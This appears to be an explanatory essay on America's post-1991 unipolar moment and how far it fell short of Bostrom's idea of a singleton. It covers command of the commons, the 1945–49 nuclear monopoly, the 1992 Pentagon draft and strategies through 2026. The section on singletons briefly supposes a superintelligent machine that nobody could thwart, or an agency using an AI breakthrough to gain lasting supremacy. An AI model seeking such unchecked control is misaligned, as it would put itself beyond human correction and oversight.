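# America's unipolar moment after 1991: how close it came to a singleton, and why it eroded

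## American predominance after 1991 and the idea of a singleton

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving the United States as the world's only superpower. For years afterwards no other state came near it in military strength, economic size or technology. Political scientists call this arrangement unipolar because it has one pole, or centre of power, whereas the Cold War had two. These years were also the closest the modern world has come to a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Unipolarity does not by itself create a singleton, because a state can be far stronger than every other state and still be unable to make them all do what it wants.

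### How the United States came to stand alone

The Soviet Union collapsed in about four months. Mikhail Gorbachev, its leader, had been negotiating a looser union with the heads of its republics when hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991. The coup failed, but it humiliated Gorbachev and made a hero of Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, then one of the fifteen republics. On 8 December Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement to dissolve the union. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

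Records collected by the National Security Archive (2021), a research group at George Washington University, show that President George H. W. Bush's administration backed Gorbachev and a central government in Moscow throughout 1991. Officials feared a civil war like Yugoslavia's, but with nuclear weapons. More than 3,000 strategic nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. But Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, thought a breakup served American interests. In October the Americans learned that Yeltsin was about to announce an economic programme for Russia alone. They asked the Russian leadership to tone the speech down, but Yeltsin went ahead. However much forty years of American competition had weakened the Soviet state, the United States became predominant in 1991 through a breakup that it had not planned and could not control.

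The Gulf War had by then shown what American forces could do without a Soviet opponent. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and early the next year an American-led coalition drove its army out. The Defense Department's report to Congress, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), ranked the Iraqi army as the fourth largest in the world. The coalition routed it in a six-week campaign that ended with a 100-hour ground assault. Iraq lost roughly 3,800 tanks and the United States fifteen. During the Cold War, an attack on a state with close ties to Moscow might have set off a superpower crisis. This time the Soviet Union joined the majority against Iraq in the United Nations Security Council, and the US Army could move a whole corps from Germany to Saudi Arabia because the threat to Western Europe had faded.

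The Gulf War tested American power under favourable conditions, as the Defense Department's own report admitted. Open desert suited tanks and aircraft, Iraq had almost no allies, and the coalition had months to prepare. The United States also depended on other countries more than the tank figures suggest. It needed Saudi Arabia's consent and bases, and it had to ask other governments for money because it had no power to tax them. They committed almost $54 billion towards its costs. The United States stopped once Kuwait was liberated, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later explained that the coalition's Arab members would have left if the United States had occupied Iraq.

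This did little to change the mood. In his State of the Union address of January 1992, Bush told Congress that a world once divided into two armed camps now recognised "one sole and preeminent power" and did not dread it.

### The "unipolar moment"

The columnist Charles Krauthammer had named the new situation while the Soviet Union still existed. In *The Unipolar Moment*, a lecture given in Washington on 18 September 1990 and published in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Krauthammer (1990) disputed the common expectation that power would spread among Japan, Germany or a united Europe, China and a shrunken Soviet Union. He argued that wealth does not turn into influence by itself, since Germany and Japan were economic giants but had done very little about Kuwait. In his view, only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict, in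 any part of the world where it chose to involve itself.

He also meant the word "moment" seriously, and expected great powers equal to the United States to appear in "perhaps another generation or so". That might take one decade instead of three or four if the Americans ruined their own economy. He blamed the country's economic troubles on low saving, low taxes and rising domestic spending, and did not think that foreign commitments would ruin the economy. Defence took 5.4 percent of national output in 1990, against almost twice that share under President Kennedy.

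A year later, in The New Republic's *The Lonely Superpower*, Krauthammer argued that the end of the Cold War had changed the structure of the world and that the Gulf War "merely revealed it". He compared the fighting in Iraq, with 143 American dead in six weeks, to the Korean War, with 54,000 dead in three years and a draw at the end. North Korea had the support of China and the communist bloc, while Saddam Hussein had no backers. The comparison is uneven, since Korea's mountains would have blunted some of the weapons that worked so well in the desert. But he was right that a small state defying Washington would find it much harder to get help from a large one in 1991 than in 1950.

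In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer (2002) recalled that readers had taken his thesis of American unipolarity for wild optimism or plain arrogance, at a time when Senator Paul Tsongas could say that the Cold War was over and Japan had won. Their doubts were somewhat understandable, because the country had gone from the apparent decline of the 1970s to undisputed first place in little more than a decade, as the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI (2016) observes. By the time of his second essay, Krauthammer thought his original forecast that unipolarity would last thirty or forty years was too modest, and he wrote of a unipolar "era".

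### The size of the lead

*American Primacy in Perspective*, an article by the Dartmouth political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), is the usual source for how far ahead the United States was at its height. It goes through the standard components of national power one at a time.

The United States' lead was widest in military power. It planned to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 biggest spenders combined. On military research and development, which determines the quality of weapons a decade or two later, it spent three times as much as the next six powers together, and more than Germany or Britain spent on their entire armed forces. Defence took only 3.5 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), compared with between 5 and 14 percent during the Cold War, so the country could have spent much more if a challenger had appeared.

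The United States' economy was twice the size of Japan's, the next largest. Its total spending on research, civilian and military, nearly equalled that of the next seven richest countries combined.

Brooks and Wohlforth thought it was new for one state to lead in all these areas at once. Earlier leading states had been strong either at sea and in trade or on land, and rivals had matched or beaten them in the other areas. Nineteenth-century Britain had the leading navy and the most trade, but France and Russia both outspent it and had bigger armies. In the early 1870s Britain and the United States each accounted for 24 percent of the combined GDP of the six leading powers, with Russia and Germany close behind. In the late 1940s the United States produced an even larger share of the world's output than it did after 1991, because the war had ruined other economies, but the Soviet army was better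 placed to seize territory in Europe and Asia.

The United States still had a large lead in 2006. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) reports that it accounted for 46 percent of the world's defence spending that year and 27.5 percent of world output at market exchange rates. China accounted for 4 percent and 5.5 percent. The economic gap is smaller when output is measured by purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. The American share of world output then falls to 22.5 percent and China's rises to 9.7 percent, which makes the American economy a little over twice the size of China's instead of five times.

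Nearly all of these measure what a state has or, in the case of spending, what it puts in, so they are little help in judging what it gets for the money.

### Counting poles

A great power is a state strong enough to sustain a serious security competition with the leading state, even if it is not the leader's equal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union, which historians count as great powers although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its day. Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. Unipolarity can therefore end while the leading state is still clearly ahead, which is one reason people disagree about whether the world is still unipolar.

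Primacy means being clearly the strongest state, and also the policy of trying to stay there. Balancing means that weaker states build up arms or form alliances to offset the strongest state's power. Balancing coalitions brought down Napoleon, and many scholars in the 1990s expected one to form against the United States.

Brooks and Wohlforth gave several reasons why other powers had not formed a coalition against the United States. It lies behind two oceans, so it frightens them less than a strong neighbour does. China, Russia, Japan and Germany are close to one another or to other capable states, and any of them that armed itself to match the Americans would alarm its neighbours first. Also, past coalitions had formed to stop a state from becoming dominant, whereas the United States already was. Several governments would have to organise against it with its knowledge, and many of them were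 its allies and benefited from the arrangement. The argument explains well why no coalition formed in the 1990s, but it is less secure as a forecast because it depends on the American lead staying as large as it was.

Analysts also disagreed about what counted as "unipolar". The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1999 that the world was not unipolar. In a unipolar system, he said, the one superpower could settle important international issues alone and no combination of other states could stop it. The United States could not do that, so he called the system "uni-multipolar". Brooks and Wohlforth replied that Huntington had changed the standard, and that nobody would have applied such a test to any earlier leading state. Krauthammer called Huntington's test a standard for divinity.

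Brooks and Wohlforth have the better case on the choice of words. Unipolarity is most useful as a description of how material resources are distributed, and Ikenberry and colleagues restrict it to that, leaving the question of influence open. But Huntington's question was a real one: could the strongest state get its way against everybody else's resistance? In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro clearly distinguishes having the most power from having that kind of control. A unipolar system, he argues, is still anarchic, because no authority stands above the states in it. The one great power cannot exert control everywhere, and others keep a good deal of freedom on the issues they care most about. If it ever grew strong enough to control the external behaviour of all other states, Monteiro would call the system hegemonic rather than unipolar.

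### What a singleton is

Bostrom's idea lies further out in the same direction. The name comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top, and gives that agency two powers:

1. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
2. It can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

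A world government, whether democratic or dictatorial, could fit this description, but Bostrom means the concept to be much broader. A superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart would be a singleton, even if it enforced only a few basic conditions such as security. So would a universally accepted moral code that its followers enforced on one another, if it was detailed enough to coordinate action worldwide. A singleton could also contain any number of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

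According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. The standard example is an arms race, in which every side might prefer that nobody raced, but none can safely stop alone and no higher authority can make them all stop. A singleton can use this ability for good or bad ends. If one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or offer a better model, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this. It might also last indefinitely if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge.

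Bostrom thinks a singleton could plausibly form when one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology, and then uses that lead to keep others from catching up. The United States was certainly ahead in the 1990s, but keeping others behind is a separate achievement.

The world is unipolar if the leading state has no rival of comparable weight. A singleton exists only if no one can defy the top agency on something important and get away with it. If a poor country of twenty million people built a nuclear bomb against the leading state's express wishes, there would still be only one great power, even if five such countries did it. But a single case would show that the leading state cannot control who holds the most dangerous weapons, and a singleton would almost certainly need that control.

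A singleton can also exist without a dominant state, as in a world republic made up of equally strong member states. Relative strength is therefore a poor measure of how close the world is to a singleton, even when one state spends far more than the others. Brooks and Wohlforth called American dominance unprecedented, but in the same article they listed a few problems that the United States could not solve alone: the environment, disease, migration and the stability of the global economy.

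## How the United States measured up to the definition of a singleton

Bostrom's definition of a singleton names specific powers, so it can show how close the United States came to being one, which spending figures cannot. Between 1991 and 2003, the United States mostly lacked these powers. It came closest in its military control of areas outside any country's territory.

### Command of the commons

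*Command of the Commons* (Posen 2003) argued that American military dominance rested on command of the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. The sea and space belong to nobody, and although airspace legally belongs to the country below it, few countries could keep American warplanes out at that height, where anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles are largely useless. By command, Posen meant that the United States got far more military use out of these areas than anyone else, could credibly threaten to shut others out, and would win any fight over them so thoroughly that the loser could not try again for a very long time. Other countries could still sail, fly and launch satellites in peacetime.

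The necessary equipment cost so much that hardly any other country could compete. The US Navy had twelve aircraft carriers, nine of them nuclear-powered, and France had the only other nuclear-powered carrier. The US Navy also had 54 nuclear attack submarines, while Russia had perhaps 20 to 30 in service. Nearly half of all active satellites in 2001 were American. The United States also ran the GPS navigation system and could electronically deny others full use of it.

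All this let the United States go to war at short notice in places where it had kept few forces, as it did in the Persian Gulf in 1991, Somalia in 1993 and Afghanistan in 2001. Nineteenth-century Britain had a similar command of the sea, but it could strike quickly only within range of its ships' guns, and its armies moved slowly inland. The United States could find targets far inland with satellites and hit them with aircraft.

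Posen expected that if another country attacked American satellites, the United States would replace them after a difficult period and insist that the attacker give up anti-satellite weapons for good. The United States would probably then claim a special role in policing space. This would closely resemble a singleton limited to orbit, with one agency preventing threats to its own supremacy. But even in orbit, the United States had competition from its friends. The European Union decided to build its own navigation system, Galileo, and the project's supporters said openly that Europe would otherwise lose its autonomy in defence.

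American command also did not extend to low altitudes or the ground. Posen called the areas where adversaries could still fight American forces with some hope of success "contested zones", and he did not expect the United States to command them soon. This limit matters for the comparison with a singleton because governments collect taxes and hold territory on the ground. Posen concluded that the United States could probably sustain its alliances and its presence in Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf, but not a policy of primacy.

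### The definition, power by power

Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy. The United States came close to securing its supremacy against foreign threats, but it could not secure its existence against Russia's nuclear forces. No foreign state was about to overtake it in the 1990s. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people but, as Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out, had little effect on American strength relative to other states, and Washington added nearly $50 billion to its defence budget without much strain. Russia had lost its empire and much of its economy, but it still had enough nuclear weapons to survive an American attack and retaliate. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has believed dominance to be achievable or safe.

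A singleton has to be able to stop its own members from dismantling it. The US government had no reason to fear a coup or a secession, but voters could have chosen at any election to give up its supremacy abroad. Huntington cites a 1997 poll in which 13 percent of Americans wanted a preeminent role in the world and 74 percent wanted to share power with other countries. He took this to mean that the country lacked the political base to create a unipolar world, but that probably overstates how much the public restrained policy. According to Posen, the national security elite of both parties settled on hegemony in the late 1990s without much reference to the voters, and the attacks of 2001 then gave the policy popular support.

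The United States could not tax other states. It had to ask its partners for money to fight the Gulf War. The nearest thing to a tax on states was United Nations membership dues, which the United States itself paid reluctantly. It had more influence over other governments' budgets through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and sets conditions on the loans. The United States held about 17 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions needed 85 percent, so it could block them alone but needed other members' votes to pass them. The IMF's conditions also bind only governments that need to borrow.

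The American record on territory is better. Saddam Hussein annexed Kuwait in 1990, and the American-led coalition reversed the annexation within seven months. This was an easy case in some ways, because Iraq had no powerful allies, the Security Council had approved the use of force, and the war restored a border that almost every government already recognised. Washington had no comparable influence over who controlled Tibet or Chechnya.

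The United States also could not count on using its allies' land. It had military installations in about three dozen foreign countries and territories, but the host governments could refuse a particular operation, and Washington had no right to overrule them. In December 1998 Saudi Arabia would not let American fighter planes based there join air strikes on Iraq, and in 2003 Turkey, a NATO ally, refused to let an invasion force cross into Iraq from the north. The United States attacked both times anyway, because it had enough bases elsewhere.

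A singleton can contain plenty of disagreement, but it also needs one agency whose decisions are final. American presidents came fairly close to this in wartime, but they found it much harder to make long-term commitments, because the Senate could block them and the next president could reverse them. That would have made it hard for the United States to run the world for decades. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits on developing countries' emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed that December, set no such limits. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. Clinton also signed the treaty founding the International Criminal Court, on the last day of 2000, and the Bush administration renounced the signature sixteen months later.

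Both treaties came into force without the United States. They are a fair test of the ability to solve global coordination problems, the one property that Bostrom thinks all singletons share. The United States could weaken such agreements by staying out, and its absence badly weakened Kyoto because it was then the largest emitter. But it could not prevent the agreements or impose a treaty it preferred. Huntington lists many issues on which the United States had only a few partners against most of the world, including land mines, UN dues and sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

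Russia and China had the same veto in the Security Council as the United States. The Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, but in the winter of 1998 France, Russia and China all opposed it. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December, no Arab government endorsed the strikes, not even Kuwait's. The vetoes did not stop the bombing, but they prevented the United States from turning its own decision into a collective one, as coordination requires.

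### Huntington's stricter test

Huntington saw much of this in 1999, which is why he refused to call the world unipolar. In a unipolar world, in his view, the superpower could settle important issues alone, against any combination of other states. He thought Rome had come close to this in the classical world for several centuries, and China had at times in East Asia. He called the world of the 1990s a "uni-multipolar" hybrid, with one superpower and several major powers. The superpower could block action by the others, but it needed the support of some of them to settle a big issue.

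Huntington gave the use of force as an example. He argued that bombing was cheap but achieved little, while a serious intervention needed approval from an international body and the help of allied troops, and had to cause no American deaths and almost no civilian ones. In his view, Washington kept making threats that it did not carry out, and was getting a reputation as a "hollow hegemon". He accepted that there had been a real unipolar moment around the Gulf War, but expected one or two uni-multipolar decades to follow, and then a world with several great powers. Nossal (1999) found "uni-multipolar" a reasonable description but rejected the forecast, arguing that the United States could not become an ordinary major power any time soon.

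Brooks and Wohlforth traced the disagreement to a change in what people noticed. Just after the Cold War, "unipolar" had meant that no other state could sustain a rivalry with the United States. Ten years later, people were used to that and noticed instead how many problems Washington could not solve. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore objected that Huntington was using a new standard that nobody had applied to earlier systems.

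Brooks and Wohlforth are right that no state has ever passed Huntington's test on a global scale. Huntington did apply his standard to earlier systems, citing Rome and China, but both were regional. The historian Paul Kennedy, whom Krauthammer quotes in support of American unipolarity, pointed out that Rome shared the world with another great empire in Persia and a larger one in China. In a later article, Brooks and Wohlforth observed that competing definitions often lead to radically different answers about whether the world ever was unipolar.

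Huntington's test is much more relevant to the question of a singleton. A state that can resolve important issues alone has something like the control over major features of the world that Bostrom's definition requires. If no combination of other states can stop it, it has also dealt with most threats to its supremacy. Any singleton would therefore pass Huntington's test.

The United States did not meet Huntington's definition of a unipolar power, and the definition of a singleton is stricter. Huntington expected even a truly unipolar power to fall eventually to internal decay or to forces from outside the system, as Rome did, and a singleton would have to prevent both. Brooks and Wohlforth defended the use of the word "unipolar" for the United States, but their reply does not change this conclusion because they admitted that there were problems America could not solve alone.

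### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States may have come closest to being a singleton in the 1940s, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It tested the first one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes two ways the United States might have used those four years to take control. It could have threatened the Soviet Union and, if necessary, attacked it before it had a bomb, or it could have used the monopoly to create a world government with itself at the centre.

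The US nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it sounds, because the stockpile was tiny until 1948. This is true in both the Department of Energy's official warhead counts and the higher counts in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

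The air force would also have had trouble delivering its atomic bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the Berlin crisis of 1948, reports that only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them between 1946 and mid-1948. The bombers needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets, and a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit the target.

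Meanwhile the Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and the United States had the equivalent of two in Germany. A policy paper that President Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that the Soviets could overrun continental Europe in about six months. American planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for a long time and then mobilise a ground army, much as in the Second World War. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, received a study of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the study found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not appreciably weaken the public's will and might even strengthen it. According to Holloway, the Joint Chiefs' next emergency war plan assumed that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

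Even so, some Americans wanted to strike first. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that the United States must be prepared to take offensive measures before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with the paragraphs on striking first bracketed for the president's attention. In a classified memo of April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, an adviser to the board, argued for a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons. Outside the armed forces, the mathematician John von Neumann favoured preventive war, as did the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times. In 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, the navy secretary and General Orvil Anderson made prominent public calls for preventive war, and Anderson lost his post as head of the Air War College over it.

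Preventive war never became policy. Gentile attributes this partly to the American ideal of not striking first and partly to doubts that Soviet threats alone could justify a war. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Memoirs can be self-serving, but this statement is consistent with his decision to keep the bombs out of military hands in peacetime.

The United States did try bargaining. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and stopped violators from using a Security Council veto to escape punishment. Such an authority would have been something like a singleton for a single technology. But the terms favoured the United States, which already had the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the Soviet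 Union would have had to start by opening its resources to a survey, while the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could still have backed out. The Soviets proposed instead that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months, when only the United States had any. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the postwar plans for international control of atomic weapons. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and many American officials saw no hurry to trade away a monopoly they expected to keep for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years,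 which was nearly right.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb had some effect on Soviet behaviour. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, pulled his troops out of Iran and let his demands on Turkey lapse. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to the bomb, although few Soviet records are available to confirm it. Yet James Byrnes, the secretary of state, found that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets, and in June 1948 they blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

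The United States had a better chance of creating a singleton in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, than in the 1990s, though the chance was still poor. Disarming the Soviet Union by force was at least conceivable then, which it no longer was by 1991. But the United States would have had to fight the strongest army in Europe with a few dozen bombs and bomber crews who missed their targets. After 1991 it faced no comparable army and could send its own forces almost anywhere, so it had more of the powers that a singleton would use.

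## The plan to prevent a new rival, from the 1992 Pentagon draft to the 2025 strategy

The United States never had a singleton's power to prevent every threat to its supremacy, but in early 1992 Pentagon officials drew up a plan to prevent some of them. The plan was a draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that the armed services use to prepare their programmes and budgets. Its first objective was to prevent "the reemergence of a new rival", in the former Soviet Union or elsewhere, that posed as large a threat as the Soviet Union had.

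### Writing the draft

Cheney, the defence secretary, wanted to keep the American lead for less money. He and his advisers thought the country could no longer spend on defence as it had in the Cold War, and they were already shrinking the armed forces.

The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008) reproduces many of the drafts and memos, though censors cut them heavily. Work began in mid-1991, while the Soviet Union still existed, under Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary for policy, and his deputy Lewis "Scooter" Libby. The first draft that September was more or less pasted together from several officials' contributions. One of them, Abram Shulsky, wrote that the United States could now be called the world's sole superpower and should stay a "generation ahead" in weapons technology.

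Zalmay Khalilzad, who worked for Libby, usually gets most of the credit for the next version. It went to the Pentagon's civilian and military leaders on 18 February 1992 as *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment* (Vesser, 1992). By then the Soviet Union was gone, and the drafters were trying to work out how the United States could remain the only superpower.

### How the plan would work

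The 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance dealt first with America's allies. It called for Washington to take enough account of the interests of the "advanced industrial nations", chiefly Japan and the countries of Western Europe, to discourage them from challenging its leadership. These countries would get a prosperous world economy and American protection, so they would gain little by building large forces of their own. The United States would support European integration but oppose any purely European defence arrangement that undermined NATO.

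The 1992 Pentagon draft also called for preventing any hostile power from dominating a region with enough resources to support a world power. It listed Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and Southwest Asia, which includes the Persian Gulf. The Gulf War was the obvious model, since it had stopped Saddam Hussein from taking control of much of the region's oil. The United States would work through alliances where it could, but it had to be able to act alone if its partners were slow.

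Under the plan, American technology would discourage rivals from competing, because they would have to match the next generation of American weapons as well as the current one. *Defense Strategy for the 1990s* (Cheney, 1993), the published version of the plan, gave research priority over buying new weapons in bulk, because the former Soviet forces were modernising much more slowly.

American troops would stay in Europe and Asia, but there would be fewer of them. Cheney planned to keep less than half as many in Europe as at the start of the decade, and more than 25,000 had left East Asia by the end of 1992. He did not want to cut much further because, he argued, nearby countries might feel vulnerable and arm against one another if the Americans left a vacuum. The February draft called for a standing force of 12 active army divisions and 15 air force wings, according to the Los Angeles Times'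 *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992).

The last element was "reconstitution", the ability to build a much larger force if a major threat appeared. The Pentagon would keep skeleton units, stored equipment and some spare production capacity. A planning paper of March 1992 assumed seven or eight years of warning. Reconstitution was partly meant to deter rivals, because a government that expected the Americans to outbuild it before it caught up might never try to compete.

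All of this depended on influencing what other governments wanted or what they thought they could get away with. The plan contained no programme for holding down a large country's economy, and the closest it came was export controls on weapons technology. The drafters even hoped that Russia would prosper as a free-market democracy, because they thought it would then have no wish to be a rival.

Cheney gave China only a few lines in the plan, mostly about keeping relations "realistic" and Taiwan armed. He also cited a forecast that the combined economies of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, would be over $100 billion larger than China's by the end of the century, but China's turned out to be much larger.

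### The leak and the rewording

A recipient of the February draft leaked it to Patrick Tyler of the New York Times, whose front-page story appeared on 8 March. Tyler reported that the source wanted the debate over post-Cold War strategy to be public.

Most reactions to the 1992 Pentagon draft were hostile. Senator Joseph Biden called the plan "nothing but a Pax Americana". John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that it was self-defeating, because other countries would hedge against a United States that was trying to keep them behind. Patrick Buchanan, who was challenging President Bush for the Republican nomination, objected that it would lead to endless intervention in other people's quarrels. Several Democratic presidential candidates that year wanted much deeper defence cuts than Bush did.

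The administration backed away from the draft, at least in public. Unnamed White House and State Department officials called it "dumb", and Bush said he had not read it. His staff prepared him to reassure Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, that Washington wanted a stronger and more united Europe.

Libby then rewrote the text, replacing "rival" with "hostile power" and "preeminent responsibility" with "leadership", and adding more about working with allies. In May the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had dropped the goal of blocking new superpowers. Wolfowitz described the same revision to Cheney as "a rather hard-hitting document which retains the substance you liked". Cheney published a version in January 1993, days before leaving office, and it received little press attention.

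Wolfowitz was mostly right about the substance. Cheney still wanted to keep hostile, undemocratic powers from dominating important regions, and to show potential rivals that they could not quickly gain a predominant military position. The new wording made almost no difference for Russia or China, but it mattered more to Germany and Japan, because the February draft had openly included discouraging friendly industrial countries from challenging American leadership. The published version left that out, although Cheney still hoped to avoid the "renationalization" of defence, a return to each ally looking after itself.

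### Was the draft an outlier?

The historian Hal Brands went through the declassified records and found that the draft summed up what the Bush administration already thought, in blunter language than most of its members liked. Many critics then and since have instead treated it as the work of a radical faction that wanted the United States to run the world alone.

The evidence for this is fairly good. In 1990 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, designed a smaller military around the idea that American superiority must not fall below a certain minimum. The Joint Chiefs wrote in January 1992 that the United States should be able to keep any potential adversary from competing with it militarily. In March, after the leak, Bush told his aides, "We must remain the active leader of the entire world." White House officials made only minor edits to the revised text, and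 Bush endorsed its approach in his last National Security Strategy.

Officials inside the government did complain about the draft, but mainly about tone and diplomacy. Scowcroft, the national security adviser in 1992, called it "arrogant" after the 2003 invasion of Iraq had soured his relations with Cheney. His own staff do not seem to have objected to the basic ideas in 1992.

Brands also thinks the strategy was a reasonable choice, which is harder to settle from the archives. The records can show that Bush's advisers agreed with one another, but Steinbruner's objection was about how foreign governments would react, and the advisers could all have been wrong about that.

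### From Clinton to George W. Bush

Bill Clinton's deputy campaign manager had dismissed the draft as an excuse for big budgets, but Clinton kept most of the strategy once in office. Les Aspin, his first defence secretary, began a review in March 1993 that was supposed to rethink American forces from scratch. Aspin's *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993) concluded that the country needed to be able to fight and win two large regional wars at nearly the same time. He thought this ability would also be a hedge against a future adversary that turned out stronger than expected.

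American defence spending fell to around 3 percent of GDP by the late 1990s, but most other countries cut theirs faster, so the American share of world defence spending stayed at roughly 35 to 40 percent. When China used missile tests and exercises to intimidate Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. William Perry, then defence secretary, said the deployment would remind Beijing that the United States was the premier military power in the western Pacific.

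George W. Bush's administration made the aim explicit again in the National Security Strategy of September 2002, which promised forces strong enough to dissuade adversaries from a military build-up that might equal or surpass American power. Several of the people behind the 1992 draft were back in government by then, with Cheney as vice president, Libby as his chief of staff and Wolfowitz as deputy defence secretary.

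The 2002 strategy went beyond the 1992 draft by emphasizing pre-emption, or attacking terrorists and hostile states before they could strike. The word "preempt" does not appear in the drafts the Pentagon had released by 2008, though the National Security Archive suspects some of the censored passages dealt with the idea. The journalist James Mann, whom the Archive quotes, saw the invasion of Iraq as part of the same vision of using overwhelming military power to shape the future.

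Toward large states, however, Bush was as mild as his father had been. His administration criticised China's military build-up but welcomed the rise of a strong, peaceful and prosperous China. It wanted to deter an arms race while trade made China, the most likely competitor, richer.

### The 2025 strategy and after

Donald Trump's second administration rejected the old ambition. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), dated November and released in December, accused earlier foreign-policy elites of seeking "permanent American domination of the entire world". It called this a "fundamentally undesirable and impossible goal", arguing that the public would not carry the burden forever, that the country could not pay for both a huge military and a large welfare state, and that free trade had hollowed out the industry on which American power depended.

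This is closer to what critics said about the 1992 draft than to the draft itself. Khalilzad and his colleagues wanted the United States to remain the strongest power and to stop a hostile equal from appearing. They explicitly ruled out making it the world's policeman, but claimed its right to choose which wrongs to address.

The White House also kept more of the old plan than its language suggests. It still wanted the United States to have the world's strongest economy and military, and to keep adversaries from dominating important regions. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council called the 2025 strategy traditional in this respect (Kroenig, Marczak and colleagues). The administration described its principle as a balance of power, but it did not propose letting any other country balance American power, and it claimed outright preeminence in the Western Hemisphere.

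The treatment of allies changed much more. The 1992 draft offered allies protection partly so that they would not feel a need for independent power. Cheney did ask them to do more, but he worried about what would happen if the United States did too little. In 2025 the White House complained that allies had shifted the cost of their defence onto Americans, and it wanted them to take primary responsibility for their own regions. NATO members had already promised to raise defence spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035.

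The Pentagon followed with a National Defense Strategy on 23 January 2026. Both documents had reportedly been delayed by arguments within the administration about China during trade talks with Beijing, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. The Pentagon said it aimed to keep anyone, including China, from being able to dominate the United States or its allies, as *Department of War Releases National Defense Strategy* (2026) reports. It said it did not want to dominate China. But it also planned to keep a "favorable balance of military power" in the Indo-Pacific, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026). A favourable balance still means being ahead, so the Pentagon had given up less than the word "balance" implies.

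Under the National Defense Strategy, the United States planned to hand regional security over to allies quickly, especially in Europe, according to *US National Defense Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. In September 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress a progress report on the strategy. Tucker thought the report glossed over depleted weapons stocks and a quiet retreat from European defence (*Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, 2026).

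### Who became a rival

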